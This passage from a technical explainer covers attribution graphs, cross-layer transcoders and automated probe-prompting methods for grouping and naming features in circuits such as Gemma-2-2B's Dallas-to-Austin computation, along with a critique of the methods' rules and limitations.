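# Automated concept probing and feature clustering for interpreting language model circuits

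## What are attribution graphs, and why are their features grouped?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model takes to produce a particular next word. Its nodes are mostly small units inside the model, and its edges estimate how much each node contributes to the nodes it connects to. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe in human terms what a trained network computes. Its current form comes from two 2025 companion papers from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

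A graph for even a short sentence can hold thousands of nodes, so a person who wants to read it first sorts the nodes into groups that stand for concepts, such as "Texas" or "capital". Sorting them by hand takes hours, and several research teams have tried to automate it. One approach measures how each node's feature responds to short test sentences written by a language model. The main alternatives cluster the features by their causes and effects, or have a language model sort written descriptions of them.

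Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model answers "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, but a person would have to think of Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. An attribution graph helps answer questions such as whether the model takes the same intermediate step.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Dallas prompt has eight tokens. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step converts these logits into the probability that each token comes next. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gives "Austin" a probability of 0.301 on this prompt.

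The model turns tokens into logits through a series of layers, 26 of them in Gemma-2-2B. Each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, for instance from "Dallas" to "is", where the model has to produce the answer. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then uses many neurons to process each position separately.

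Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. The usual account, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers look instead for features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active on some inputs and that researchers treat as one part of the computation. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features, find many features that match human concepts, but these are less useful for tracing circuits. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that such a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so its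 path through an MLP is hard to follow.

A transcoder gets around this difficulty. It is a trained substitute for an MLP layer, which takes the same input and computes the layer's output through sparsely active features. Effects then run from feature to feature, with no tangle of neurons between them. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. If x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

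a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ)),

where E is a learned encoder matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of D(k→ℓ) · a(k) over all layers k up to ℓ, where each D is a learned decoder matrix. Training minimises the squared difference between this reconstruction and the real MLP output, together with a penalty that keeps most features silent.

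The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent. Its features are easier to interpret than neurons, but some are still polysemantic, which matters when people decide which features to group.

### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with transcoder features and call the result a replacement model. By itself, this model only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same most likely token as the original on half of the test prompts, after the team had removed very easy cases. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add fixed error terms to correct the difference between the transcoder output and each MLP's output, and they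 freeze the attention patterns (which positions attend to which, and how strongly) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, although it may use a different mechanism.

Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, which gives the edges a clear meaning. But it also means the graph shows what information passed from "Dallas" to "is", not why attention moved it. On some prompts, the graph therefore misses the key step. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph leads from the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens following "(b)" and skips the selection of 1945. Grouping the nodes cannot restore a step that is missing from the graph.

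The graph's nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. Each feature node represents a feature at a particular position, so a feature that is active on two tokens appears twice. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the fixed linear weight between source and target. The weights of a feature node's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold applies.

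A node may matter to the answer without touching it directly, and influence measures its contribution along all paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to one. With the resulting numbers in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

A node's influence is its entry in B for the output logits, averaged according to their probabilities.

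Suppose that in a small made-up graph without token nodes, the "Austin" logit gets 0.5 of its input from a Texas feature, 0.3 from a capital feature and 0.2 from a Dallas feature. The Texas feature in turn gets 0.8 of its input from the Dallas feature and 0.2 from a "state" feature. The Dallas feature has the weakest direct edge to the answer of the three, but its influence is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the Texas feature, because it also acts through the Texas feature.

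Pruning by cumulative influence ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined share of the total influence reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the miniature example keeps only the Dallas and Texas features; at 0.95, it also keeps the capital feature. Ameisen and colleagues use 0.8 by default and acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. Their graph for a prompt about a fictional acronym has 236 nodes at 0.95, 55 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. Because the calculation ignores the signs of the edges, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that works for it.

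Researchers estimate influence from the replacement model and check it by intervening on the original model. They suppress a feature by reducing its activation to zero or to a negative multiple of its former value, then passing the changed contribution on to later layers. They amplify a feature by multiplying its activation by a factor greater than one, or by switching on a feature that was inactive. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and compared the change in later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is decent support for short stretches of a graph. The two models agree considerably less as the effects travel through more layers.

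### Automatic descriptions of single features

A feature in a new graph is identified only by its number in a dictionary. To find out what it responds to, a researcher looks at texts in which it is active and at the output tokens that it promotes or suppresses. Some features are easy to name. Those in early layers often respond to one word, and those in late layers often make the model more likely to output one word. The late-layer kind are output-promoting features, and the papers give them labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to name.

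Language models can write such descriptions too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, trace the standard procedure to Bills and colleagues (2023). One language model, the explainer, uses examples of a unit's activity to propose a description. A second, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on some text. The description scores well if the predictions track the real activations. For example, if the explainer proposes "mentions of Texas" for a feature that is equally active on "Oklahoma", the simulator will predict no activity on "Oklahoma", which will lower the score.

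Paulo and colleagues applied automated description at a much larger scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and automated description is now a routine first step. For example, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model five activating texts per feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses most. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

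A high score shows that a description fits the texts on which a feature is active, but not that the feature does anything of interest in the model. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that such scores can be similar for a trained model and one with random weights.

Even a perfect list of feature descriptions would not explain the Dallas prompt, because it would include Texas and capitals without showing that the first depends on "Dallas" or that both feed "say Austin". A feature's general meaning can also differ from its role on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model correctly completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in a different typographical case or context. Their descriptions differ, but only the word's initial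 D matters on this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes.

The texts that activate a feature can also mislead researchers about its function. When the same team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the texts that activated it. The feature turned out to detect the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, which is an earlier step in the calculation.

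### Supernodes by hand

The solution in both Anthropic papers is the supernode, a group of features that the researcher treats as one node because they seem to play the same part in the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues use supernodes to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the Dallas prompt (with the word "Fact:" in front). They examine the features one by one and form groups including "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which reduces the graph to a diagram that fits on a page. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". On a second path, "capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The model also uses shortcuts that bypass the intermediate step, so the two-step route is real but only part of the computation.

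The team fixed the labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. When the researchers took California features from a parallel prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas group, the model answered "Sacramento". *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories, describes a similar two-step path in Gemma-2-2B, again with shortcuts. The Dallas circuit has since become the usual test case for automatic methods.

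Grouping is needed partly because transcoders can split one concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a single "say during" feature active on all of them. Every candidate they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features. The type of transcoder also affects how often features repeat across layers. On an analogy prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Some of the features people merge by hand are therefore repeats that a different transcoder would not have produced.

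*Circuit Tracing* has no fixed rule for grouping features into a supernode. It groups features with similar contexts of activation, features with similar effects on the output, or features with similar edges, depending on the claim being made about the mechanism. The aim is generally for members to promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. The paper deliberately keeps polysemantic features if one of their meanings is relevant to the prompt. For example, in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

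That decision is defensible, since the feature does contribute to the answer about basketball. But it means that a supernode's label describes what its members share on one prompt, so readers cannot assume the label applies to other prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping process "inherently somewhat subjective", say that it probably loses information, and leave readers to decide whether the groups are sensible. Grouping also makes it harder to compare prompts, because different features from what looks like the same group may be active on each. The interventions provide only a coarse check, because suppressing 20 features together may have the expected effect even if some of them don't belong in the group.

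### The hours behind a diagram

Birardi and Paulo report that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features. Their graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182. The number depends heavily on pruning and on the transcoder. Patel and colleagues, who use single-layer transcoders and a much stricter threshold, get 42 features for the same prompt. People who annotate by hand keep even fewer. The human version on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the insides of language models, groups 21 features into five supernodes. A person reading a graph therefore decides which nodes to ignore as well as which belong together.

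Neuronpedia generates a graph in a few seconds, but reading one takes one to two researcher-hours according to Patel and colleagues, who cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Birardi and Paulo repeat a reported figure of about two hours for an experienced person. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site by the time of the 2025 landscape review. At one to two hours each, annotating them all would take one person roughly four to eight years of full-time work. Much of that work would not produce satisfying insight if the experience of Lindsey and colleagues with Claude 3.5 Haiku is typical, since their graphs did so for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

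Labour aside, researchers have a scientific reason to want more graphs. In the landscape review, Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Learning that requires comparing many related prompts. The review therefore lists among its open questions whether grouping supernodes, finding the key pathways and testing them can become "more systematic or even automated".

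Ameisen and colleagues had already tried clustering features by their decoder vectors, which represent what a feature writes into the model, and by the pattern of edges in the graph. Neither approach, nor any other automated one they tried, covered the full range of groupings they needed. This may be because they used different kinds of similarity for different claims, while a clustering algorithm needs someone to choose one kind beforehand.

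## How does a language model write probe prompts for a circuit?

Probe prompting defines similarity in advance. Two features belong together if they respond alike to the same set of short texts, called probe prompts. Birardi (2025) introduced the method in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, and Birardi and Paulo later applied it to circuits about US states, books, products and paintings. A language model writes the prompts, so what the method can find out about a feature depends on the sentences that model produces.

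### Why one prompt is not enough

Suppose a feature is active on "is", the last token of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It may detect the word "is", respond to the context, such as a sentence about American geography, or make the answer "Austin" more likely. All three explanations predict the same activation, because the prompt has only one "is", which appears in only one context and comes right before the answer. An algorithm that compared features by their activations on the eight tokens of this prompt would group all three kinds together.

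A feature active on "Dallas" might represent the city, Texas, large cities in general or any American place name. To tell these apart, a researcher needs other texts for which each possibility predicts different activity. Similarly, a feature active on "is" in a text about geography might detect the word or represent the geography. "The sky is" contains the word but no geography, so a feature that detects "is" should be active on it and a geography feature should not.

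### Extracting concepts and writing probes

The language model works in two passes. In the first, it reads the seed prompt, together with the output if there is one, and lists the main concepts. Each gets a type and a short description. For the Dallas prompt with its answer "Austin", the list includes:

- Dallas (entity): a large Texan city
- Texas (entity): a state in the American Southwest
- capital (relationship): the city from which a state or country is governed

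The list includes Texas although the prompt never mentions it. The language model added this intermediate step, so the list already contains a hypothesis about the circuit before anyone has measured a feature. A list of only the words in the prompt would miss this step, which is the most interesting part of the circuit. But if the circuit uses a concept that the language model doesn't list, that concept will have no probe. Birardi suggests asking for five to eight concepts for a factual prompt and eight to twelve for a more complex one.

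In the second pass, the language model turns the concepts into probes that keep the form of the seed prompt but vary its content. The probe for Dallas is "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas." It gives the concept's type, followed by a description, "is" and the concept, much as the seed prompt gives a description, "is" and the answer. The shared form lets researchers compare what a feature does at similar points in different sentences. Birardi's first version used five to ten probes, and Birardi and Paulo use four or five per circuit.

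The software then runs every probe through the model under study and records each selected feature's activation on each token. These measurements go into the activation signature. Fixed rules use the signature to group the features and name the groups.

In the 2025 version, users could review and edit the proposed concepts before the second pass, or supply their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the probes, and Birardi checked them by hand, rejecting any that were malformed or repeated another's meaning. Checking the probes takes far less time than examining hundreds of features, but it gives the reviewer considerable influence, because every feature in the graph is measured on the probes that remain.

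Writing the probes is also the hardest step to repeat exactly. Birardi sampled them from a language model at a temperature of 0.7, so their wording varies from run to run, while the later steps are deterministic. The appendix to the 2026 paper paraphrases the instructions to the model instead of quoting them. Birardi and Paulo released the finished probes, so other researchers can reproduce the groups from the same sentences, but this does not test whether newly written probes would produce the same groups.

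### What the Dallas probes can separate

In the published example, Birardi labels feature 74108 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B "Say capital". On the Dallas probes, the feature is active mainly on "is" and "the", and it peaks at 63.31 on the token immediately before "capital".

A feature that only detected "is" should be about equally active on every "is" and not on "the". A feature that responded to sentences about government should also be active on their content words. The peak just before "capital" fits neither explanation, but would be expected of a feature that prepares the model to output that word. The five sentences help distinguish these three explanations, which the seed prompt alone could not do.

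However, the feature is also active on "is" in probes about other things, so it may be responding partly to any point where a description has ended and a term should follow. The probes also don't show whether it prepares the model to say "capital" in particular or a range of related words such as "headquarters".

A peak on "is" in the probe "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" is also hard to interpret. This type of language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on "is" cannot depend on "Dallas". At that point it may well be predicting "Houston", or the "a" of "a great place to live". Describing a feature that peaks there as one that promotes "Dallas" assumes that the model was predicting "Dallas". The measurements that Birardi lists for each probe don't include the model's prediction at that point. Recording it would be an easy improvement, and one could then discard probes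 that the model would not have completed as written.

The Dallas probe contains both "Texas" and "Dallas", so a feature for either concept should be active somewhere in it, and only the position of the peak distinguishes the two. A Texas probe built on the same pattern would read "entity: A state in the southwestern United States is Texas." This probe doesn't mention Dallas, so a feature active on the last word of both probes is unlikely to be specific to the city. A probe for "capital" built from the description in the list above would mention neither place, and a Texas feature should be inactive on it. A probe for one concept therefore serves as a rough negative test for the others.

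### Shared words and missing negatives

Probes that keep the form of the seed prompt also repeat some of its words. If all five probes contain "is", a feature that detects "is" will peak on that word in all five, and so will a feature that prepares whatever answer comes next. Both features look perfectly consistent, but the first one's consistency comes from the template.

Birardi acknowledges this risk and gives the same example, "is" appearing in every probe. His answer is to vary the entities and the syntax, including changing statements to questions, and to combine results over several probes. Varying the entities does not help with a word that appears in every probe, and varying the syntax conflicts with the instruction to preserve the form. A more direct remedy is a probe in which "is" occurs twice but only the second occurrence comes right before the answer, such as "It is true that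 a city in Texas is Dallas." A detector of "is" should respond to both occurrences, whereas a feature that prepares a place name should respond mainly to the second. In a probe without the word, such as "Texas has a city called Dallas", the place-name feature should still respond and the "is" detector should not.

The wording must still resemble the seed prompt in some respects. When Birardi used the English probes on a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the activations were incoherent and yielded no valid groups. Results improved after he added French probes and adjusted the lists of words that the software treats specially. Since he changed both, it isn't clear how much of the failure was due to the English probes.

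A more serious limitation is that every probe is a positive variation, written to bring up a concept that the circuit is thought to contain. Positive probes can show that a feature responds to Texas in several contexts, but they are poor at showing that it doesn't respond to Oklahoma. The "capital" probe is only an easy negative test for Texas, since a feature for US states in general wouldn't respond to it either.

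Birardi and Paulo leave two methods to future work: near-miss probes, which differ from a positive probe in one concept, and agentic probing, in which a language model would choose each test after seeing the result of the previous one. Their current probes for Delaware and Rhode Island follow the same five sentences as those for Dallas. This makes the circuits easy to compare, but if the probes fail to separate two kinds of feature in one circuit, they will probably fail in the others too.

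A near miss for Texas is easy to construct. Because the model reads from left to right, the last word of the Dallas probe can be dropped without affecting anything before it. That leaves "A city in Texas, USA is", and the near miss is "A city in Oklahoma, USA is". The two texts differ in a single word. Suppose the method has proposed the label "Texas" for a feature from the Dallas graph, and a researcher compares its activation on the name of the state:

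| On "Texas" | On "Oklahoma" | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | The label is supported. The seed prompt does not contain the word "Texas", so the feature is not just a detector for that word. |
| Strong | Equally strong | The label is too narrow. The feature may represent US states or place names in general. |
| Strong | Weak | Texas may be the best example of a wider class, such as southern states. More neighbours are needed. |
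| None | Strong | The label is wrong. |
| None | None | There is no verdict, because the sentence does not bring up the feature at all. |

The last case is why the positive probe is kept alongside the negative one. If a feature is inactive on "Texas", its inactivity on "Oklahoma" is little evidence of what it represents. Activity on "is" needs to be compared separately across the two sentences. A feature equally active on "is" in both may detect the word itself or help the model output the name of any city. A feature active on "is" only after "Texas" may carry information about the state or help the model output the names of Texas cities.

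Each near-miss prompt, which tests a concept close to the intended one, rules out only one alternative. If a feature that seems to represent Texas doesn't activate on a prompt about Oklahoma, it could still represent both Texas and New Mexico. A researcher therefore has to decide which neighbouring concepts are worth checking.

### Other methods that test a feature on generated inputs

Several systems already generate inputs to test what a feature represents, but they describe features one at a time and do not group them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to agentic probing. It works on features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, starting from the ten texts that activate a feature most. A language model proposes several rival hypotheses about the feature and writes a test sentence for each. After measuring the feature's activation on the sentence, the system accepts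 the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or tries another sentence. It can accept more than one hypothesis, which suits polysemantic features.

The instructions call for at least one negative-control hypothesis about what might leave the feature inactive, and a later review step can call for more negative sentences. Two of the examples show why negatives matter. Neuronpedia's automated description of one Gemma-2-2B feature mentioned multithreading and locks but didn't specify the limits of the feature's response. The feature was active on locking commands in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door." The description of a transcoder feature in another small model, Qwen3-4B, was English contractions with "n't", but the feature was active on "can't" and inactive on "won't" and "don't". Positive sentences containing "can't" would not have shown that the description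 was too broad.

Han and colleagues compared their descriptions with Neuronpedia's on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. In one test, a language model wrote new sentences from each description, and a sentence counted as a success if the feature reached at least half its highest activation on the original ten texts. In layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.80. The rate rose in all twelve layers tested, though ten features per layer is a small sample. Gains were smaller when a language model used the description to predict activations on unseen text. In the same layer, the correlation between predicted and real activations rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

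The two results differ partly because the tests measure different things. The first test uses only positive sentences, so it favours narrow descriptions. If a feature responds to "can't" and also to something unrelated, a description that mentions only "can't" can still get a perfect score. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a similar measure, with the same weakness, for neurons in vision models. It calculates the proportion of images generated from a proposed concept that activate the neuron.

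Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, evaluate existing descriptions and do include negatives. A language model writes texts from a description, and the comparison texts are drawn at random from ordinary writing. If p is the proportion of pairs in which the generated text activates the feature more than the random one, the score, which they call clarity, is

G = |2p − 1|.

Clarity is 0 when the two kinds of text are indistinguishable (p = 0.5) and 1 when they separate completely. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Texts generated from that description did not reliably activate the feature, so its clarity was low, even though the natural texts that activated it most contained the word "belt".

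The team chose not to generate the negatives because a language model told to avoid a concept may produce unnatural text. That is a good reason to word near misses carefully, but replacing "Texas" with "Oklahoma" doesn't require the model to avoid anything. Random negatives are also easy to distinguish from the positives. Few random texts mention any US state, so a feature that responds to any state could get a high clarity score under the label "Texas".

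A second measure, purity, is better at detecting such a feature. A language model rates whether natural texts contain the concept, and the score drops if texts without it activate the feature strongly. When Puri and colleagues applied their measures to published descriptions of units in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. Even in the top tenth by simulation score, purity was worse than average. A description can predict activations well on the texts chosen for scoring and still omit much of what the feature responds to.

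Vision researchers have an advantage here because they can change one part of an image without changing the rest. Rott Shaham and colleagues published MAIA in 2024, a vision-language model with tools for designing experiments on other vision models. Han and colleagues describe its use in finding what features are selective for and where models fail. A compact version of its instructions in *AnyBottle* (2026) lists tools for retrieving the images that activate a unit most, generating new images, editing them and measuring the unit's response. The agent must conclude within 25 rounds. Editing makes near misses easy to produce, but those instructions let the agent decide whether to try any. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces a system inspired by MAIA that also tests its conclusion on newly generated images and can run more experiments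 if the results don't fit.

These agents can examine a feature more closely than is possible with five fixed sentences, but running them on a whole graph takes many tokens. Han and colleagues report that their default setting uses about 26,500 language-model tokens per turn, so a single turn for each of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph would use about 31 million. The tests also differ from feature to feature, so their results can't be compared to decide which features belong together. Near-miss probes written once per circuit and shared by all features would avoid both problems. Birardi needed 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor to measure 40 features on five probes, and adding a near miss for each probe would roughly double that time.

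## How do activations on the probes become named groups?

Running the probes gives each feature one activation for every token of every sentence. For the Dallas circuit, that means five rows of numbers for each of 1,182 features, which is too much to read directly. The software reduces each feature's rows to a few summary numbers, called its activation signature. It uses the signature to assign the feature a role, then picks a word to name the feature after, and finally merges features with the same role and name. These steps don't use the language model that wrote the probes.

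*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning for 2026) applies its rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches determines the role.

### Five numbers for each feature

For each probe, the software finds the feature's peak, which is the token where the feature is most active, ignoring the marker that opens every text. It treats about 87 English words as function words, including forms of "be", articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Names, nouns and other informative words count as content words. A feature that peaks on a content word such as "Texas" probably responds to Texas, whereas a late-layer feature that peaks on a function word such as "is" may be helping to predict the next token.

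Peak consistency measures how reliably a feature responds to one word. If w is the word on which the feature peaks most often, then

peak consistency = (probes in which w is the peak) / (probes that contain w).

Three of the five Dallas probes contain "Texas", so a feature that peaks on the word in two of them scores 0.67. Probes without the word don't count against the feature, which is reasonable, since a Texas feature wouldn't be expected to respond to them. But only one probe contains "Dallas", so any feature whose main peak is "Dallas" gets a perfect score from a single sentence.

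The number of distinct peaks counts the different words on which the feature peaks across the probes. Birardi illustrates the two measures with an imaginary feature that peaks on "Dallas" 90 percent of the time, on "Houston" 5 percent and on "Texas" 5 percent. He calls it a stable Dallas detector, but it has three distinct peaks, and his own rule for single-word detectors allows only one.

The share of peaks on function words is

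function-word share = (peaks on function words) / (all peaks).

The function-versus-content difference compares how high the activations go rather than how often they peak. Let F be the feature's highest activation on a function word and C its highest on a content word. Taken relative to the larger of the two, the difference in percent is

D = 100 × (F − C) / max(F, C).

On this scale, a value of 50 means that function words activate the feature twice as strongly as content words do. Birardi's 2025 account instead describes the 50 percent threshold as the share of probes whose peak falls on a function word. That would make the threshold redundant, because a separate condition already requires a share of 90 percent.

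Sparsity measures how concentrated the activity is within one probe:

sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak,

where the mean runs over the probe's tokens. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token of an eight-token text and zero on the others. The mean is 1.25 and the sparsity is 0.875. If the activations are 10, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 2, the mean is 6 and the sparsity only 0.4, because the feature is active throughout the sentence. The signature uses the median over all probes, so one unusual sentence has little effect.

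These numbers often rest on very few observations. In Birardi's first Dallas run, 40 features produced 70 peaks on five probes, fewer than two per feature on average. The word "is" accounted for 42.9 percent of the peaks. Another 27.2 percent fell on "entity" and the colon after it, which appear only because each probe begins with its concept's type. Content words such as "city" and "capital" accounted for 20 percent.

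### Rules for assigning a role

The software checks the following conditions from top to bottom.

| Order | Role | Conditions | Form of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-token detector | Peak consistency of at least 0.80 and no more than one distinct peak | Texas |
| 2 | Output-promoting feature | Function-versus-content difference of at least 50 percent, function-word share of at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
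| 3 | Relationship feature | Median sparsity below 0.45 | (Texas) related |
| 4 | Concept detector | Layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of the peaks on content words | city |
| 5 | Excluded | None of the above | None |

A single-token detector responds to one word wherever it occurs. A concept detector responds to several related words, such as synonyms or inflections. Relationship features are active across a whole phrase. Birardi interprets them as connecting concepts, such as a state and its cities, but activity across a phrase doesn't by itself show that a feature represents a relation, since a polysemantic feature could equally produce it.

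Birardi's feature 44686 in layer 20 peaks on "Dallas", "is" and "Texas" in different probes. It has three distinct peaks, so it is not a single-token detector, and the peaks on city and state names bring its function-word share below 0.90. It can count as a concept detector if its activity is concentrated enough that the relationship rule doesn't apply and at least half of its peaks are on content words. Birardi's earlier procedure also classified it as a content feature and named it "Texas".

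With five probes or fewer, a feature reaches a function-word share of 0.90 only if every peak falls on a function word, because four peaks out of five give 0.80. A feature with a single peak can still pass easily if that peak is on a word like "is".

The order of the rules can also decide the result. A layer-20 feature that peaks on "is" in all five Dallas probes may well be preparing the answer each time, which would make it a clear example of an output-promoting feature. But its peak consistency is 1 and it has one distinct peak, which is enough for the first rule to classify it as a detector of the word "is" before the software checks its layer.

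The 2025 version handled such conflicts differently. If a feature met the conditions for more than one role, the software calculated a score for each:

score = 0.4 × peak consistency + 0.3 × confidence in the role + 0.2 × fit of the layer + 0.1 × consistency of the sparsity.

The feature then got the role with the highest score. The feature's layer could therefore count in favour of the output-promoting role even when the feature also looked like a word detector. Scoring also made each decision harder to check, since a reader had to calculate four terms and accept their weights. With a fixed order, a reader only has to find the first rule that the feature satisfies, but the order becomes an important assumption.

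### What the layer conditions do

Features that detect "is" and features that prepare an answer after "is" can have identical peaks, but their layers help to distinguish them. Feature 40780, in layer 0, peaks on "is" in Birardi's probes. At that depth, the model has had very little opportunity to bring information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, so the feature is unlikely to be preparing "Austin". The software requires an output-promoting feature to be in layer 7 or later, so it names this one "is" instead.

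The first Dallas run placed seven layer-0 features in the "is" group. Birardi suggests that they raise activity at the answer position, which later features use. The probe measurements fit equally well with the simpler explanation that these features respond to the word "is".

The same threshold limits what the method can discover. Birardi's "Say (Austin)" group ran from layer 7 to layer 22, which he takes as a possible sign that the model builds up its answer gradually. But the group starts at the first layer the rule allows, so similar features may exist in layers 5 and 6 under other names. The finding that output-promoting features occur in later layers therefore follows partly from the definition. The threshold was chosen for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and a model with 12 or 60 would need a different one.

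### How a feature gets its name

The software names each single-token or concept detector after the content word on which it peaks most strongly. A blacklist keeps uninformative words such as "entity" and "attribute" out of the names. If a feature has no peak on a content word, the software uses the word at the feature's position in the seed prompt, which is why the layer-0 features are named "is".

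Output-promoting features need another step, because a name like "Say (is)" would be useless. The software searches up to seven tokens from the peak for the nearest content word. It searches forward from "is", "the", an auxiliary verb or most prepositions. It searches in both directions from a comma or "and", and prefers the word ahead if two are equally close. A feature that peaks on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)".

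The search assumes that the feature promotes the next content word in the probe, but the model might have been about to produce something else. The assumption also gets weaker with distance, because the feature is unlikely to have been promoting a content word six or seven tokens after the peak. Birardi acknowledges that a wider window makes the choice more ambiguous, while a narrower one misses some targets.

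According to the 2025 specification, the software should look backward from the word "of", so a peak on "of" in "capital of Texas" would point to "capital". The released code looked forward and would have found "Texas". Birardi lists this as an error to be fixed, but looking forward is better for labels that begin with "Say", because a feature active on "of" can affect only the words that follow.

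Group labels keep only the first word of a name, so "New York" becomes "New". Birardi's Oakland circuit contains a group called "United", presumably from "United States". Someone reading a single circuit can guess what such a label means, but a program comparing circuits by name could confuse New York with New Mexico.

To name a relationship feature, the software combines the feature's activations on each content word across all probes and picks the word with the highest value. The candidates are the words of the seed prompt and the names already given to other features. The winning margin can be small. One layer-1 feature was named "(capital) related" with a value of 101.81 for "capital", compared with 97.75 for "containing" and 92.93 for "seat". Another, named "(Texas) related", scored 100.97 for "Texas", 91.24 for "Dallas" and 90.70 for "state". Each name suggests that the feature responds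 mainly to one concept, but it responds almost as strongly to several others.

Birardi checked the names of five groups by comparing them with the words that had the highest combined activation, and all five matched. The match was guaranteed for the relationship features because the software had used the same criterion to choose their names. An independent check would need sentences that were not used in the naming.

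### Feature 74108, step by step

Feature 74108 in layer 20 is the "Say capital" example from the discussion of the Dallas probes. The table gives the five sentences, without their opening labels, and the content word that the search finds from the last "is" or "the".

| Probe | Concept | Sentence | Word found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dallas | A city in Texas, USA is Dallas | Dallas |
| 2 | Austin | The capital city of Texas is Austin | Austin |
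| 3 | Texas | A state in the United States is Texas | Texas |
| 4 | capital | The primary city serving as the seat of government … is the capital city | capital |
| 5 | containing | the state in which a city is located is the state containing | state |

In the fourth probe, the feature reaches its overall maximum of 63.31 on "the", just before "capital". In the second, it peaks on "is", just before "Austin". Since "is" occurs in all five probes but is the peak in at most four, its peak consistency cannot exceed 0.80. That could still be enough for a single-token detector, but the feature fails the first rule because it peaks on two different tokens.

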